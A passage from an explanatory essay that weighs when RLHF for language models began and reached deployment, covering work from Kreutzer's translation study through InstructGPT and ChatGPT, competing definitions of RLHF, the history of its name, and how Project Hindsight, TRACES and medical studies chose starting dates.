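Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, used both human feedback and a reward model. They blamed unreliable ratings for the disappointing results of an earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of a shopping site. So they had university students judge 800 translations of TED talks from German into English. Sixteen students rated single translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen compared pairs.

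They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Correcting for some students marking more generously than others raised the figure for ratings to 0.28. A reward model fitted to the corrected ratings was also more accurate than one fitted to comparisons, and training the translation system on its predictions raised the BLEU score by more than one point.

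This goes against the view that people compare more reliably than they rate, which much of the work since 2011 had relied on. Ziegler and colleagues, however, first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10 and found that the scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the model's changing output. Knox and Stone had predicted this kind of drift in 2008. The two findings are compatible because Kreutzer's students judged a fixed set of translations, so they had no changing output to get used to. Comparisons are therefore most useful when the model keeps improving while people judge it.

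*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) claimed that nobody had evaluated how reliable the preferences were in either OpenAI project. This criticism seems too harsh, since both teams reported how often labellers agreed with researchers. In 2019, those agreement rates were the main clue to what had gone wrong.

The third project appeared in the same month as Ziegler's paper. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used existing human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, five for each of 500 articles. They first showed that ROUGE is a poor guide to individual summaries, since more than half of those with good ROUGE scores were not good according to people. They then fitted a reward model on top of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that turns text into numbers but isn't designed to write.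 Their best version learned from pairs of summaries which one people had rated higher, using the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for ROUGE.

Böhm and colleagues trained two summarisers on this reward and ran a small test of each. The first selects sentences from the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 for the better of two rival systems. The second also selects sentences, but a separate network then rephrases them. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles at 2.20 when it was trained on the learned reward and 1.75 when it was trained on ROUGE.

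In both systems, reinforcement learning affected only the choice of sentences. Neither policy was a pretrained language model learning to write better, so Böhm's project had the pretrained reward model of 2019 but not the pretrained policy. Counting Böhm's project as the first would move the date by less than three weeks, because Ziegler and colleagues discuss it as concurrent work.

Two dialogue projects from 2019 came close in other ways. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned dialogue models on rewards learned from people, but put the rewards in a form that allowed ordinary supervised training. Jaques and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the penalty, but inferred people's preferences from how they behaved in conversation instead of asking for judgements.

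Kreutzer's work is the most serious challenge to a 2019 date. It combines real human judgements, a learned reward model and reinforcement learning on a neural network that writes text. If RLHF for language requires nothing else, it began in May 2018, four and a half years before ChatGPT. But Kreutzer's system only translated, so training could only make it better at translation. Ziegler and colleagues took a model that had learned from text of all kinds and used one method to train it to write happier stories, more vivid stories or summaries. ChatGPT depends on that flexibility. RLHF on general pretrained language models therefore still dates from 2019, although systems had learned text tasks from people's judgements before then.

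### First use or first success

The case for 2020 is that the method had not clearly worked before. A reader of the 2019 paper could reasonably have concluded that RLHF could make a language model write happier text on request but led it to just copy text on harder tasks. The 2020 results showed that training on human preferences could make a model do better than the examples it had imitated, on a task people might want done. Christiano, who worked on both papers, thought the method looked ready for production only after the second.

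But the lag should include the time it takes to make a proposal work. Counting from 2020 leaves out the year the team spent finding out why the summaries were bad, changing how it worked with labellers and training larger models. If the count always began at the first success, a technique that took ten years to get working would look as fast as one that worked immediately.

The method itself also changed little in 2020. The objective has the same form in both papers, and the 2019 team had already tried supervised fine-tuning first and announced the move to batches. The 2019 team published code too, but only for a smaller version of GPT-2 and for comparisons collected before training. *GPT-2 preference learning*, an outside user's account of applying the method to text such as poetry, attributes the method to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. It treats the 2019 paper as an extension of that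 method to GPT-2 and lists the 2020 paper as a follow-up.

So 2019 is the better starting date for RLHF on language models. Counting from 2020 measures only how long a product takes once researchers have good evidence that a technique works. That can be useful for judging a technique already at that stage, but it understates how long a new idea takes to become a product.

OpenAI announced the first paper on 19 September 2019. Stiennon and colleagues posted theirs on 2 September 2020 and later published it at the NeurIPS conference as *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. ChatGPT therefore came three years, two months and 11 days after RLHF's first use on a general pretrained language model, and two years, two months and 28 days after its first clear success.

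## 2022: the deployments that could end the count

OpenAI began offering developers instruction-following models almost two years before it released ChatGPT. Developers used them through the company's API, a paid service that lets their software send text to OpenAI's models and get replies. If OpenAI trained one of those models with RLHF, the count should arguably end at that model's release instead of ChatGPT's.

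The obvious candidate is the deployment of InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced on 27 January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI said that this family of models had become the default on its API, that RLHF was the core technique, and that the company had never before applied its alignment research to a product. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI released a 68-page paper about the models the same day. The preprint followed in March.

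### How OpenAI built InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2 with up to 175 billion parameters. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper who by then helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) of how such a model can miss the point of a request. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce an explanation of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts text that fits the pattern of a web page. The resulting model, InstructGPT, produced an answer about people going to the Moon and taking pictures of what they saw.

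The team applied the three steps from its work on summaries to whatever customers asked for. Summaries made up only 4% of the requests, while 46% asked the model to write something new, such as a story. Most prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers try out the models. At first, few people gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so the labellers wrote prompts themselves, basing some on the uses that people had described when applying for access to the API.

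About 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, labelled the data. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000. Another 31,000 prompts had no human labels and were used only for reinforcement learning.

For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine replies. Ranking nine replies gives 36 comparisons, and each reply appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once and averaging the loss over them, so the model scored each reply only once. The averaging also keeps a prompt with 36 comparisons from counting six times as much as a prompt with six.

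Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and worried that developers would not adopt techniques with a high one. Strengthening the penalty for leaving the starting model didn't fully solve the problem and made the replies score much lower. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training worked better, since the model continued to train on next-word prediction while it learned to score well with the reward model. This removed most of the losses.

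Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

Labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions.

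The test favoured InstructGPT in one respect, because customers had written many of the prompts for earlier instruct models. But the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, or when the outputs were judged by labellers who had produced none of the training data. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts, so the small model's win doesn't mean that it knew more than the large one.

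Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only to imitate demonstrations, and labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. This is a better test of reinforcement learning than the comparison with GPT-3, which lacked both the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning. The result is some evidence against Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well. As with the summaries, though, spending the same effort on more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

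On tasks where the reply should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT also invented facts in 21% of replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but its replies were far more toxic than GPT-3's when it was asked to be toxic. The labellers had put helpfulness to the user first during training, so the model mostly followed instructions.

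### The models that customers actually got

These results describe the models in the paper, which were not the ones on the API. In a footnote to the January announcement, OpenAI explained that the deployed models had learned from the same human feedback, but with a "slightly different training method" that it would describe later. It eventually did so in a model index for researchers, which listed the following methods:

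| Models on the API | How OpenAI trained them |
|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | Imitation of replies written by people |
| text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and some smaller models | Imitation of replies written by people, and of model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to human comparisons |

OpenAI called the method in the middle row FeedME. Suppose a model writes four replies to a prompt, and labellers rate them 7, 7, 4 and 2. Under FeedME, the next model learns to imitate the two replies rated 7 and isn't trained on the others. With RLHF, a reward model would also learn that the reply rated 4 is better than the one rated 2. FeedME has no reward model to score new replies, so its human feedback covers only the replies people have rated.

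The index surprised some close observers. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected an earlier LessWrong forum post whose title had attributed odd behaviour in text-davinci-002 to RLHF. The mistake was easy to make, because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for models trained in different ways. A reply on Microsoft's support site, *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, quotes the index as calling text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model too.

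So January 2022 is a poor date to end the count for RLHF. By then people's judgements were shaping a product, but the index lists no instruct model before text-davinci-003 as trained with reinforcement learning. The earlier instruct models may have benefited from RLHF indirectly. According to the index, FeedME distilled the best outputs of all OpenAI's models, and if some of those came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, the instruct models learned to imitate it.

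Someone could still end the count in January 2022 by treating any training on human ratings as RLHF, but the same definition would then have to apply to the start of the count. It would be inconsistent to exclude an early method because it lacked a reward model and then end the count at a product that also lacked one.

January 2021 is an even less suitable end point. OpenAI put the first instruct model on the API as a beta that month, but Ouyang and colleagues write that the early versions had learned only from demonstrations, so their training used no human judgements of the model's own behaviour.

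The March 2022 preprint described a method and was not itself a deployment. It shows that OpenAI had a working RLHF model for instructions months before the company listed one on the API. A count that ends with the preprint therefore measures how long it took to get RLHF working on a broad range of requests.

### Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022. If the index is right, it was the first instruction-following RLHF model that developers could use through the API. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* cites Leike as saying that it was largely equivalent, but not identical, to the InstructGPT models, and that people rated it higher although it wasn't fundamentally more capable than the model underneath.

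ChatGPT followed on 30 November. OpenAI wrote in the announcement, "We trained this model using Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)", and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Since ChatGPT had a reward model and a reinforcement learning stage, the comparison must be to the method in the InstructGPT paper, not to FeedME. OpenAI combined the trainers' new conversations with the InstructGPT examples, which it had rewritten as dialogue. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022.

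OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful replies, and illustrated the difference with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted. OpenAI picked this single example, but Ouyang and colleagues had already reported that InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. They suspected that the training data contained too few questions with such premises.

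Ending the count at text-davinci-003 instead of ChatGPT shortens any lag by less than a month, because both were released in November. The choice matters more for what the lag measures.

### What counts as deployment

A company can deploy a technique internally by having its own staff use the resulting models. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT models with reinforcement learning by January 2022, when it published results for them. For a safety technique, internal use may be the most important kind of deployment, because a company can run its most capable systems for months before selling them. But outsiders usually learn of internal use late or never, so they can rarely check when it began.

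Paid developer access is easier to date, and for RLHF it began with text-davinci-003. That access shows that customers could build products on the technique, but it doesn't show that those products were widely used. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the people whose prompts shaped the model came partly from the company's own circles.

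Mass public use of RLHF began with ChatGPT. Anyone could open a free account and use the model for whatever they liked, so the release counts as a deployment for most questions about RLHF's influence, even though OpenAI called it a research preview and said it wanted feedback. It is also the event people usually have in mind when they ask how long RLHF took. That makes it the best end date for the count, although customers could already use an RLHF model before then.

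A stricter standard would require several laboratories to adopt the technique. One company might choose a technique out of habit or because its inventors work there, as some of RLHF's inventors did at OpenAI. Adoption by competitors is better evidence that the technique is useful.

Other laboratories were studying RLHF before ChatGPT. Lambert lists Sparrow, a dialogue system from DeepMind, among the research applications of 2019 to 2022, but a research system doesn't meet the standard. Lambert also notes that Anthropic published extensively on the method during 2022. Even after ChatGPT succeeded, many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, and a popular view was that imitating good replies was enough. Many groups working in the open also couldn't afford the human judgements, which required data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

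According to Lambert, RLHF spread to other leading models from 2023 onwards. His examples include Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2, for which Meta documented five rounds of RLHF. He writes that by late 2023, training on preferences had become a minimum requirement for releasing a good model.

Some of that training no longer used a reward model. In May 2023, other researchers had published direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It has the same objective as RLHF but fewer components, and open models trained with it began to succeed that autumn. Adoption by several laboratories therefore dates from 2023, but it has no exact date, and by the end of that year it is hard to separate the spread of RLHF from that of direct preference optimisation.

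As of 2026, RLHF is one part of post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert describes it as the main source of a model's style and manner, and lists it alongside imitation and a newer form of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The InstructGPT reward model learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts, whereas *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes reward models trained on millions of human judgements.

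## Which definition of RLHF makes which work the first

Each candidate for the first RLHF work shares some features with ChatGPT and lacks others. The last row of the table is ChatGPT, because a definition of RLHF that excludes it can't be used to measure how long RLHF took to reach ChatGPT.

| Work | Human signal is itself the reward | Learned reward model | Human judgement is the only objective | Comparisons | Long horizon | Neural networks | Real human feedback, and how much | Pretrained language model |
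|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot (2001) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3,171 signals from 254 users | No |
| Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen robot (2006) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | One user study | No |
| TAMER (2008) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 9 trainers | No |
| Akrour and colleagues (2011) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Policy only | None | No |
| Cheng and colleagues (2011) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No |
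| Knox and Stone (2012) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 19 trainers | No |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 5,500 comparisons per task | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 60,000 comparisons per summary dataset | Yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Large batches of comparisons | Yes |
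| ChatGPT (2022) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Rankings by OpenAI's trainers | Yes |

Some entries need explaining. Cobot estimated how much reward each action would eventually bring but had no separate model of how people would judge an action. Knox and Stone pointed out that TAMER's formula is a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, so the "No" in its row means that it had no network with several layers. For Akrour and colleagues, the "Yes" under "only objective" describes their design, not their simulations, in which a rule stood in for the expert. For entries from 2019 on, the same column leaves out the penalty for straying from the original model.

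The definition of RLHF can't require a long horizon, because that would exclude ChatGPT while including Cobot. As Lambert notes, RLHF for language models often has a horizon of a single step.

### Definitions that select 2001, 2008 and 2011

*Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) defines an RLHF agent as one that receives a human teacher's feedback "in addition to the reward signal". The kitchen robot of 2006 fits, because it added people's signals to the reward for its task. Some systems from the 1990s arguably fit too, such as an agent that took advice people had written in a programming language. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* begins its history of preference learning with that agent. Read literally, the definition covers almost any kind of hint but excludes ChatGPT, the best-known example of RLHF, because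 ChatGPT had no separate task reward for the feedback to supplement.

A simpler definition drops the other reward and requires only that an agent learn from rewards people give it. Cobot met this definition in 2001, and ChatGPT also meets it if a reward model's score counts as a reward from people. But the definition groups together methods with very different limits. Cobot needed a person to give every reward, while ChatGPT's language model could train on scores for replies that nobody had read. Counting from 2001 therefore includes years before these agents could train on predicted judgements, which later made the method affordable.

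Requiring a learned model of people's judgements moves the date to 2008. This definition includes TAMER, ChatGPT and the works in between that learned such a model, but excludes Cobot and the kitchen robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), a textbook, similarly defines RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with "learned preference models". TAMER fits that definition if a preference is simply what someone likes. But the chapter goes on to the Bradley-Terry formula, so "preference" probably means a choice between two things, which would make the date 2011.

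Lambert's use of the term weakens the objection that the 2008 definition is too wide because TAMER has no policy apart from its reward model. He calls rejection sampling "the most basic RLHF technique", although it needs no reinforcement learning algorithm. In rejection sampling, a language model writes several replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the language model learns to imitate the highest-scoring one. TAMER's reward model likewise scores possible Tetris placements, but TAMER plays the highest-scoring one instead of learning to imitate it.

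The imitation step matters because afterwards the language model can write good replies without the reward model, whereas TAMER needs its model to choose every move. It is therefore reasonable to require a separate policy, which makes the date 2011, when Akrour and colleagues searched for policies that scored well on a learned objective. Counting ratings as well as comparisons does not make the date earlier, because Knox and Stone's agents of 2010 also received the task's own reward. If the judgements must also come from real people, the date is 2012, when Knox and Stone dropped the task's reward.

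### Whether comparisons are essential

Requiring comparisons also makes the 2011 work the first, but that requirement is harder to justify. If OpenAI had asked its trainers to score ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 10 and fitted the reward model to those scores, the chatbot might have been worse, but it would be odd to say that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF. In Kreutzer's translation study, ratings even produced a more accurate reward model than comparisons did, once the researchers had corrected for generous and harsh raters.

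The two kinds of judgement are also less distinct than they look. In the paper that introduced COACH, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. People rated every step on a slider, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, some people saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, others saw it avoid them by a roundabout route, and others saw it take the best route. In the third round, everyone saw the dog take the roundabout route.

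The first step of that round got an average rating of 9.8 from people who had previously seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the roundabout one, and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one. The step was the same each time, so people must have been rating it partly against what the dog had done before. Only the group with the bad dog differed reliably from the others, and the task was tiny. Still, a rating can contain a comparison that the trainer never states, which makes it hard to justify a definition of RLHF that depends on the difference between ratings and comparisons.

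### Definitions that select 2017 and later

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues added a deep network as the reward model, fitted to comparisons people made. Using neural networks does not by itself make their work the first RLHF, because both 2011 groups had used small ones. The amount of human feedback doesn't either, because Cobot received more human signals than some of the 2017 robots did.

A definition that requires all of this makes 2017 the start of RLHF, but it also limits RLHF to neural networks. If engineers someday replaced neural networks with something better and kept the rest of ChatGPT's training unchanged, the result would no longer be RLHF by that definition. Christiano and colleagues called their paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and "deep" would be redundant if the rest of the title already implied it. The definition describes deep RLHF, an important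 branch of RLHF that began in 2017.

If RLHF requires a pretrained language model, the first work dates from 2019. This definition is too narrow, whereas the one that makes Cobot the first is too broad. Requiring a language model excludes the robots and Atari agents of 2017, although Lambert writes that the early applications of RLHF were often control problems. The requirement works well for defining a narrower subject, RLHF for general language models.

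The narrowest definition requires the three-step recipe of demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues followed it in 2020, but one of Ziegler's models had gone through the same steps in 2019. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* credits Ibarz and colleagues, who worked on Atari games in 2018, with imitating expert demonstrations before applying RLHF. Lambert writes that OpenAI established the canonical version with InstructGPT in 2022. The 2020 work is the first only if the definition requires a language model, excludes Ziegler's less successful attempt, and does not require the recipe to have become standard.

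The most defensible definitions of RLHF in general put the first work in 2008 or 2011, depending on whether they require the system to train a policy separate from its reward model.

### How surveys and textbooks date it

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) places the origin of RLHF "in its modern guise" in the two papers from Athens in 2011. But its definition of RLHF covers any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement learning agent, including feedback that falls outside preference-based reinforcement learning, such as scalar feedback and good-or-bad critiques. TAMER and Cobot both meet that definition, which puts the start of RLHF before 2011.

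Kaufmann and colleagues avoid a contradiction by classing TAMER as one of the early methods that learned directly from human rewards, and dating the start of more indirect approaches to 2011. This description of TAMER is odd because TAMER first fits a model to the rewards. They seem to regard that model as a value function, since they write that TAMER interprets feedback as samples of the optimal action-value function, which is the long-term value of each action under the best policy.

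The survey also sets criteria for which works to cover. Human feedback must be the only source of truth about the objective, and the system must learn a reward model from it. People must give the feedback interactively during training, but the method must not require their constant presence or make the agent wait for them. TAMER fails because its trainer had to watch the agent play, Akrour's method because the robot had to wait for each ranking, and Cheng's because it had no reward model. The 2017 method meets all the criteria. The survey therefore supports 2001, 2011 or 2017 as the starting date, depending on whether a reader uses its definition, its history or its selection criteria.

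Kaufmann and colleagues say that researchers don't agree on these terms and that their own definitions are an interpretation of current usage. They may also emphasize 2011 partly because one of them, Eyke Hüllermeier, helped develop preference-based reinforcement learning and co-wrote the 2012 paper that made it a general framework.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), an analysis of the method for language models, contradicts one of these criteria. It describes RLHF as collecting human feedback offline, fitting a reward model to it, and using that model in place of people during training. It cites Christiano and colleagues for the essence of this method, but they collected comparisons while the policy trained. Knox and Stone's 2012 experiment fits the description better, because people had rated the Mountain Car agents before the new ones trained. Stiennon's alternating batches fall in between. "Interactive"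 and "offline" make more sense as descriptions of common practice, for robots and language models respectively, than as parts of a definition.

Lambert's textbook, in the version of 11 September 2026, also gives more than one beginning. He credits TAMER, but he also writes that the 2017 work introduced RLHF. He says the field began with the idea of solving hard problems with only basic preference signals as guidance. The 2011 papers have a better claim by that description, but his short history goes from TAMER and COACH to 2017 and leaves the earlier work on preferences to a survey. He says he deliberately concentrated on recent work that led to ChatGPT, so the omission isn't evidence against 2011.

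Two details in that history are misleading. Lambert writes that TAMER used its reward model to learn a policy, which makes it sound more like ChatGPT than it was. He also writes that COACH appeared "concurrently or soon after", though his own bibliography dates it to 2017. MacGlashan and colleagues, who name TAMER as an inspiration, posted the COACH paper in January of that year, about eight years and five months after TAMER. The mistake doesn't affect any starting date, because COACH has no reward model, but it obscures the fact that researchers were still proposing new ways to learn directly from people's signals five months before Christiano's preprint.

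Lambert and colleagues also treat the 2017 paper as early RLHF, but they trace the ideas behind it from 1662, when the *Port-Royal Logic* advised readers to weigh how likely a good or an evil was as well as how great, through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure and the psychology of animal training. None of the definitions of RLHF covers work that old, since they all require an agent to train. Two of the four tasks Ziegler's team studied were already summarization, so Lambert and colleagues are wrong to write that the team trained a reward model across general benchmarks and that the focus on summaries came later.

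In a statement about his interest in AI safety on the Future of Life Institute's page *Brad Knox*, Knox writes that his dissertation "pioneered the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) approach". The claim is stronger for the 2012 dissertation than it would be for TAMER in 2008, given the experiments he and Stone had done by 2012. The biography for his May 2025 talk, Stanford EE's *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference*, more modestly describes the dissertation as early pioneering work on "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning", a much wider field.

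In the abstract of the same talk, Knox describes RLHF algorithms as assuming a link between what a person wants and which of two options they choose. TAMER's trainers never chose between options, so his early work would not count as RLHF under that description. He was probably describing how RLHF works today rather than defining the term, but the abstract shows how easily the term's meaning can shift, even for one researcher.

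### The history of the name

The name has a separate history from the method. In 2012 Knox and Stone wrote about reinforcement learning "from human reward", and in January 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues wrote about reinforcement learning "from human trainer feedback". Christiano and colleagues called their approach preference-based reinforcement learning, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. The exact phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" appeared in the abstract of Nguyen's July 2017 translation paper.

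Kaufmann and colleagues say that researchers coined the term later, as an alternative to "preference-based reinforcement learning". They cite a December 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, the InstructGPT paper, and the announcement of ChatGPT. But Nguyen and colleagues had used the same words at least four years before Askell's paper, and a 2020 paper on learning from logged feedback had them in its title. Both accounts can be right, because Nguyen and colleagues were using the words as an ordinary description, while Kaufmann and colleagues may mean the abbreviation, or the phrase as a fixed name for learning from comparisons.

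The titles of papers that Lambert cites show the change in the method's name. OpenAI's 2017 and 2019 papers have "human preferences" in their titles, and its 2020 paper on summarization has "human feedback". Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant has the full phrase, "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Lambert confirms that people regularly called the method "reinforcement learning from human preferences" in its early days.

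Dating RLHF by its name works poorly, whichever use one picks. The system in Nguyen's abstract lacked a learned objective. Askell's paper appeared less than a year before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had been training language models this way for more than two years. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* credits Askell and colleagues only with using large language models to model general human preferences, and says that the InstructGPT team and the Anthropic group applied RLHF to such models afterwards.

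The name also doesn't reliably indicate what a system does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) has almost the whole phrase in its title, but it extends COACH, which uses feedback directly, with deep networks and contrasts this approach with attempts to learn human preferences. OpenAI also used the name in January 2022 for API models trained without a reward model. A search for the phrase would find Nguyen's translation system but miss Akrour's robot, whose training was far more like ChatGPT's.

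## How studies of other technologies choose a starting date

Researchers were arguing about how to choose starting dates long before RLHF. In the 1960s, two American studies traced new technologies back to the research behind them. One looked back about twenty years and found that basic research had contributed almost nothing directly. The other looked back as far as the 1850s and found that basic research had contributed most of the important steps. Medical researchers later had the same difficulty choosing a starting date when they measured how long discoveries take to reach patients.

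### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know whether this had improved its weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers compared most of these systems with older ones that did a similar job. They looked for components that depended on new knowledge, asked the designers where they had got that knowledge, and then asked each person named the same question until they reached whoever had the idea.

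They counted "events", each a new idea together with the work that first showed it was feasible. They documented 710, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search might have found. Of these, 91% were technology research and 9% were science research. An improved howitzer needed five to seven events, while the step from the first Minuteman missile to the second needed about 50.

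*Project Hindsight* (1967), a paper in the journal *Science*, summarised the results. Chalmers Sherwin, who had started the project at the Pentagon, wrote it with Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project. They compared the new weapons with systems in use 10 to 20 years earlier, and found that only 10% of the innovations behind the improvement had existed when engineers designed the older system. They also found that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge without a particular problem in mind.

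These percentages depend on how far back the teams looked. If the older system had used a cruder version of a technology, they traced the technology back only to when that system was developed. Otherwise they went back to about 1945, or for some scientific work to 1935. They treated anything earlier as common knowledge. Isenson acknowledged that a count of every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations in these weapons would far exceed the number of recent events.

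### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study in response. The IIT Research Institute published it in 1968 as TRACES, short for "Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science". It followed five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas.

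About 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, which roughly corresponds to Hindsight's undirected science. This research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of ferrites, which early computers used for memory, starts with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. Most of the events were in the 1930s. Ferrites were first used commercially in the early 1950s, well over fifty years after the crystal chemistry. Someone who looked back only twenty years from then would find most of the work from the 1930s but miss the crystal chemistry.

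### How far the look-back explains the disagreement

Much of the basic research in TRACES was too old for Hindsight to count, so Hindsight's low figure doesn't show that such research was useless. Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also warned against drawing conclusions about the long-term value of undirected science from a study of this period.

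But the look-back can't explain the whole difference. The Polaris missile entered service in 1960, so the 1935 limit for science let its team go back 25 years, well into the period when TRACES found the largest amount of basic research. For most of Hindsight's systems, the teams also found fewer and fewer events the further they went back beyond the five years before development began. This suggests that a longer look-back would have added relatively little, although the teams relied on old files and people's memories, so they may have missed older work.

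The two studies also classified research differently and looked at different kinds of progress. Hindsight counted the development of a new material as technology, while TRACES could count it as non-mission research if nobody had a practical use in mind. Hindsight looked at what made a weapon better than its predecessor, so it left out whatever the two weapons had in common. TRACES looked at how an innovation became possible, which leads further back in time.

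Neither study's percentages measure how important the research was, because a count gives a minor improvement and a major discovery the same weight. Hindsight defended this by pointing out that the transistor would have been little use in a missile's guidance computer without small capacitors and light power supplies. That is a fair argument about how a particular missile came to work, but it is less convincing as a way of judging research in general, since the transistor made many other devices possible too.

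Looking further back also causes problems. In a footnote, Sherwin and Isenson considered comparing a military radio from 1966 with one from 1916, but thought it would be much harder because almost every part had changed. Researchers who set no time limit have to decide which early precursors to include, and if they go back far enough, they will find basic science behind almost anything.

### Twenty-four years in medicine

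In a study published in *Science* in September 2008, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues at the University of Ioannina in Greece counted instead from the first published description of a treatment or of the substance behind it, with no fixed limit. *The Long and Winding Road(map)*, a blog post from that month, explains that they first selected important medical interventions with clinical articles from 1990 to 2004 that other researchers had cited more than 1,000 times, and then worked backwards.

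The median time from the first description to the first highly cited article was 24 years, and half of the interventions took between 14 and 44 years. The time from first description to first specific use ranged from 0 to 221 years. These lags can be very long because the first description may have nothing to do with medicine. If a chemist describes a gas in 1780 and doctors first give it to patients in 1990, the lag is 210 years, even if nobody thought of it as a treatment for the first 200.

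The end date needs as much care as the starting date. The study's 24 years end with a highly cited article, and by then doctors may have been using the treatment for years or may not have adopted it yet. Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research* nevertheless presents the study as showing how long an observation in basic science takes to produce a viable therapy.

### The three meanings of seventeen years

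People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that three sources had arrived at this number by measuring different things:

| Source of the figure | Start | End | Where the 17 comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren (2000) | Original research | Use in practice | A sum of average times for separate stages |
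| Grant and colleagues (2003) | Oldest of four generations of papers | Most recent paper | Three of five advances in the care of newborns |
| Wratschko (2009) | Discovery of a drug | Commercial sale | The top of a range that starts at 10 years |

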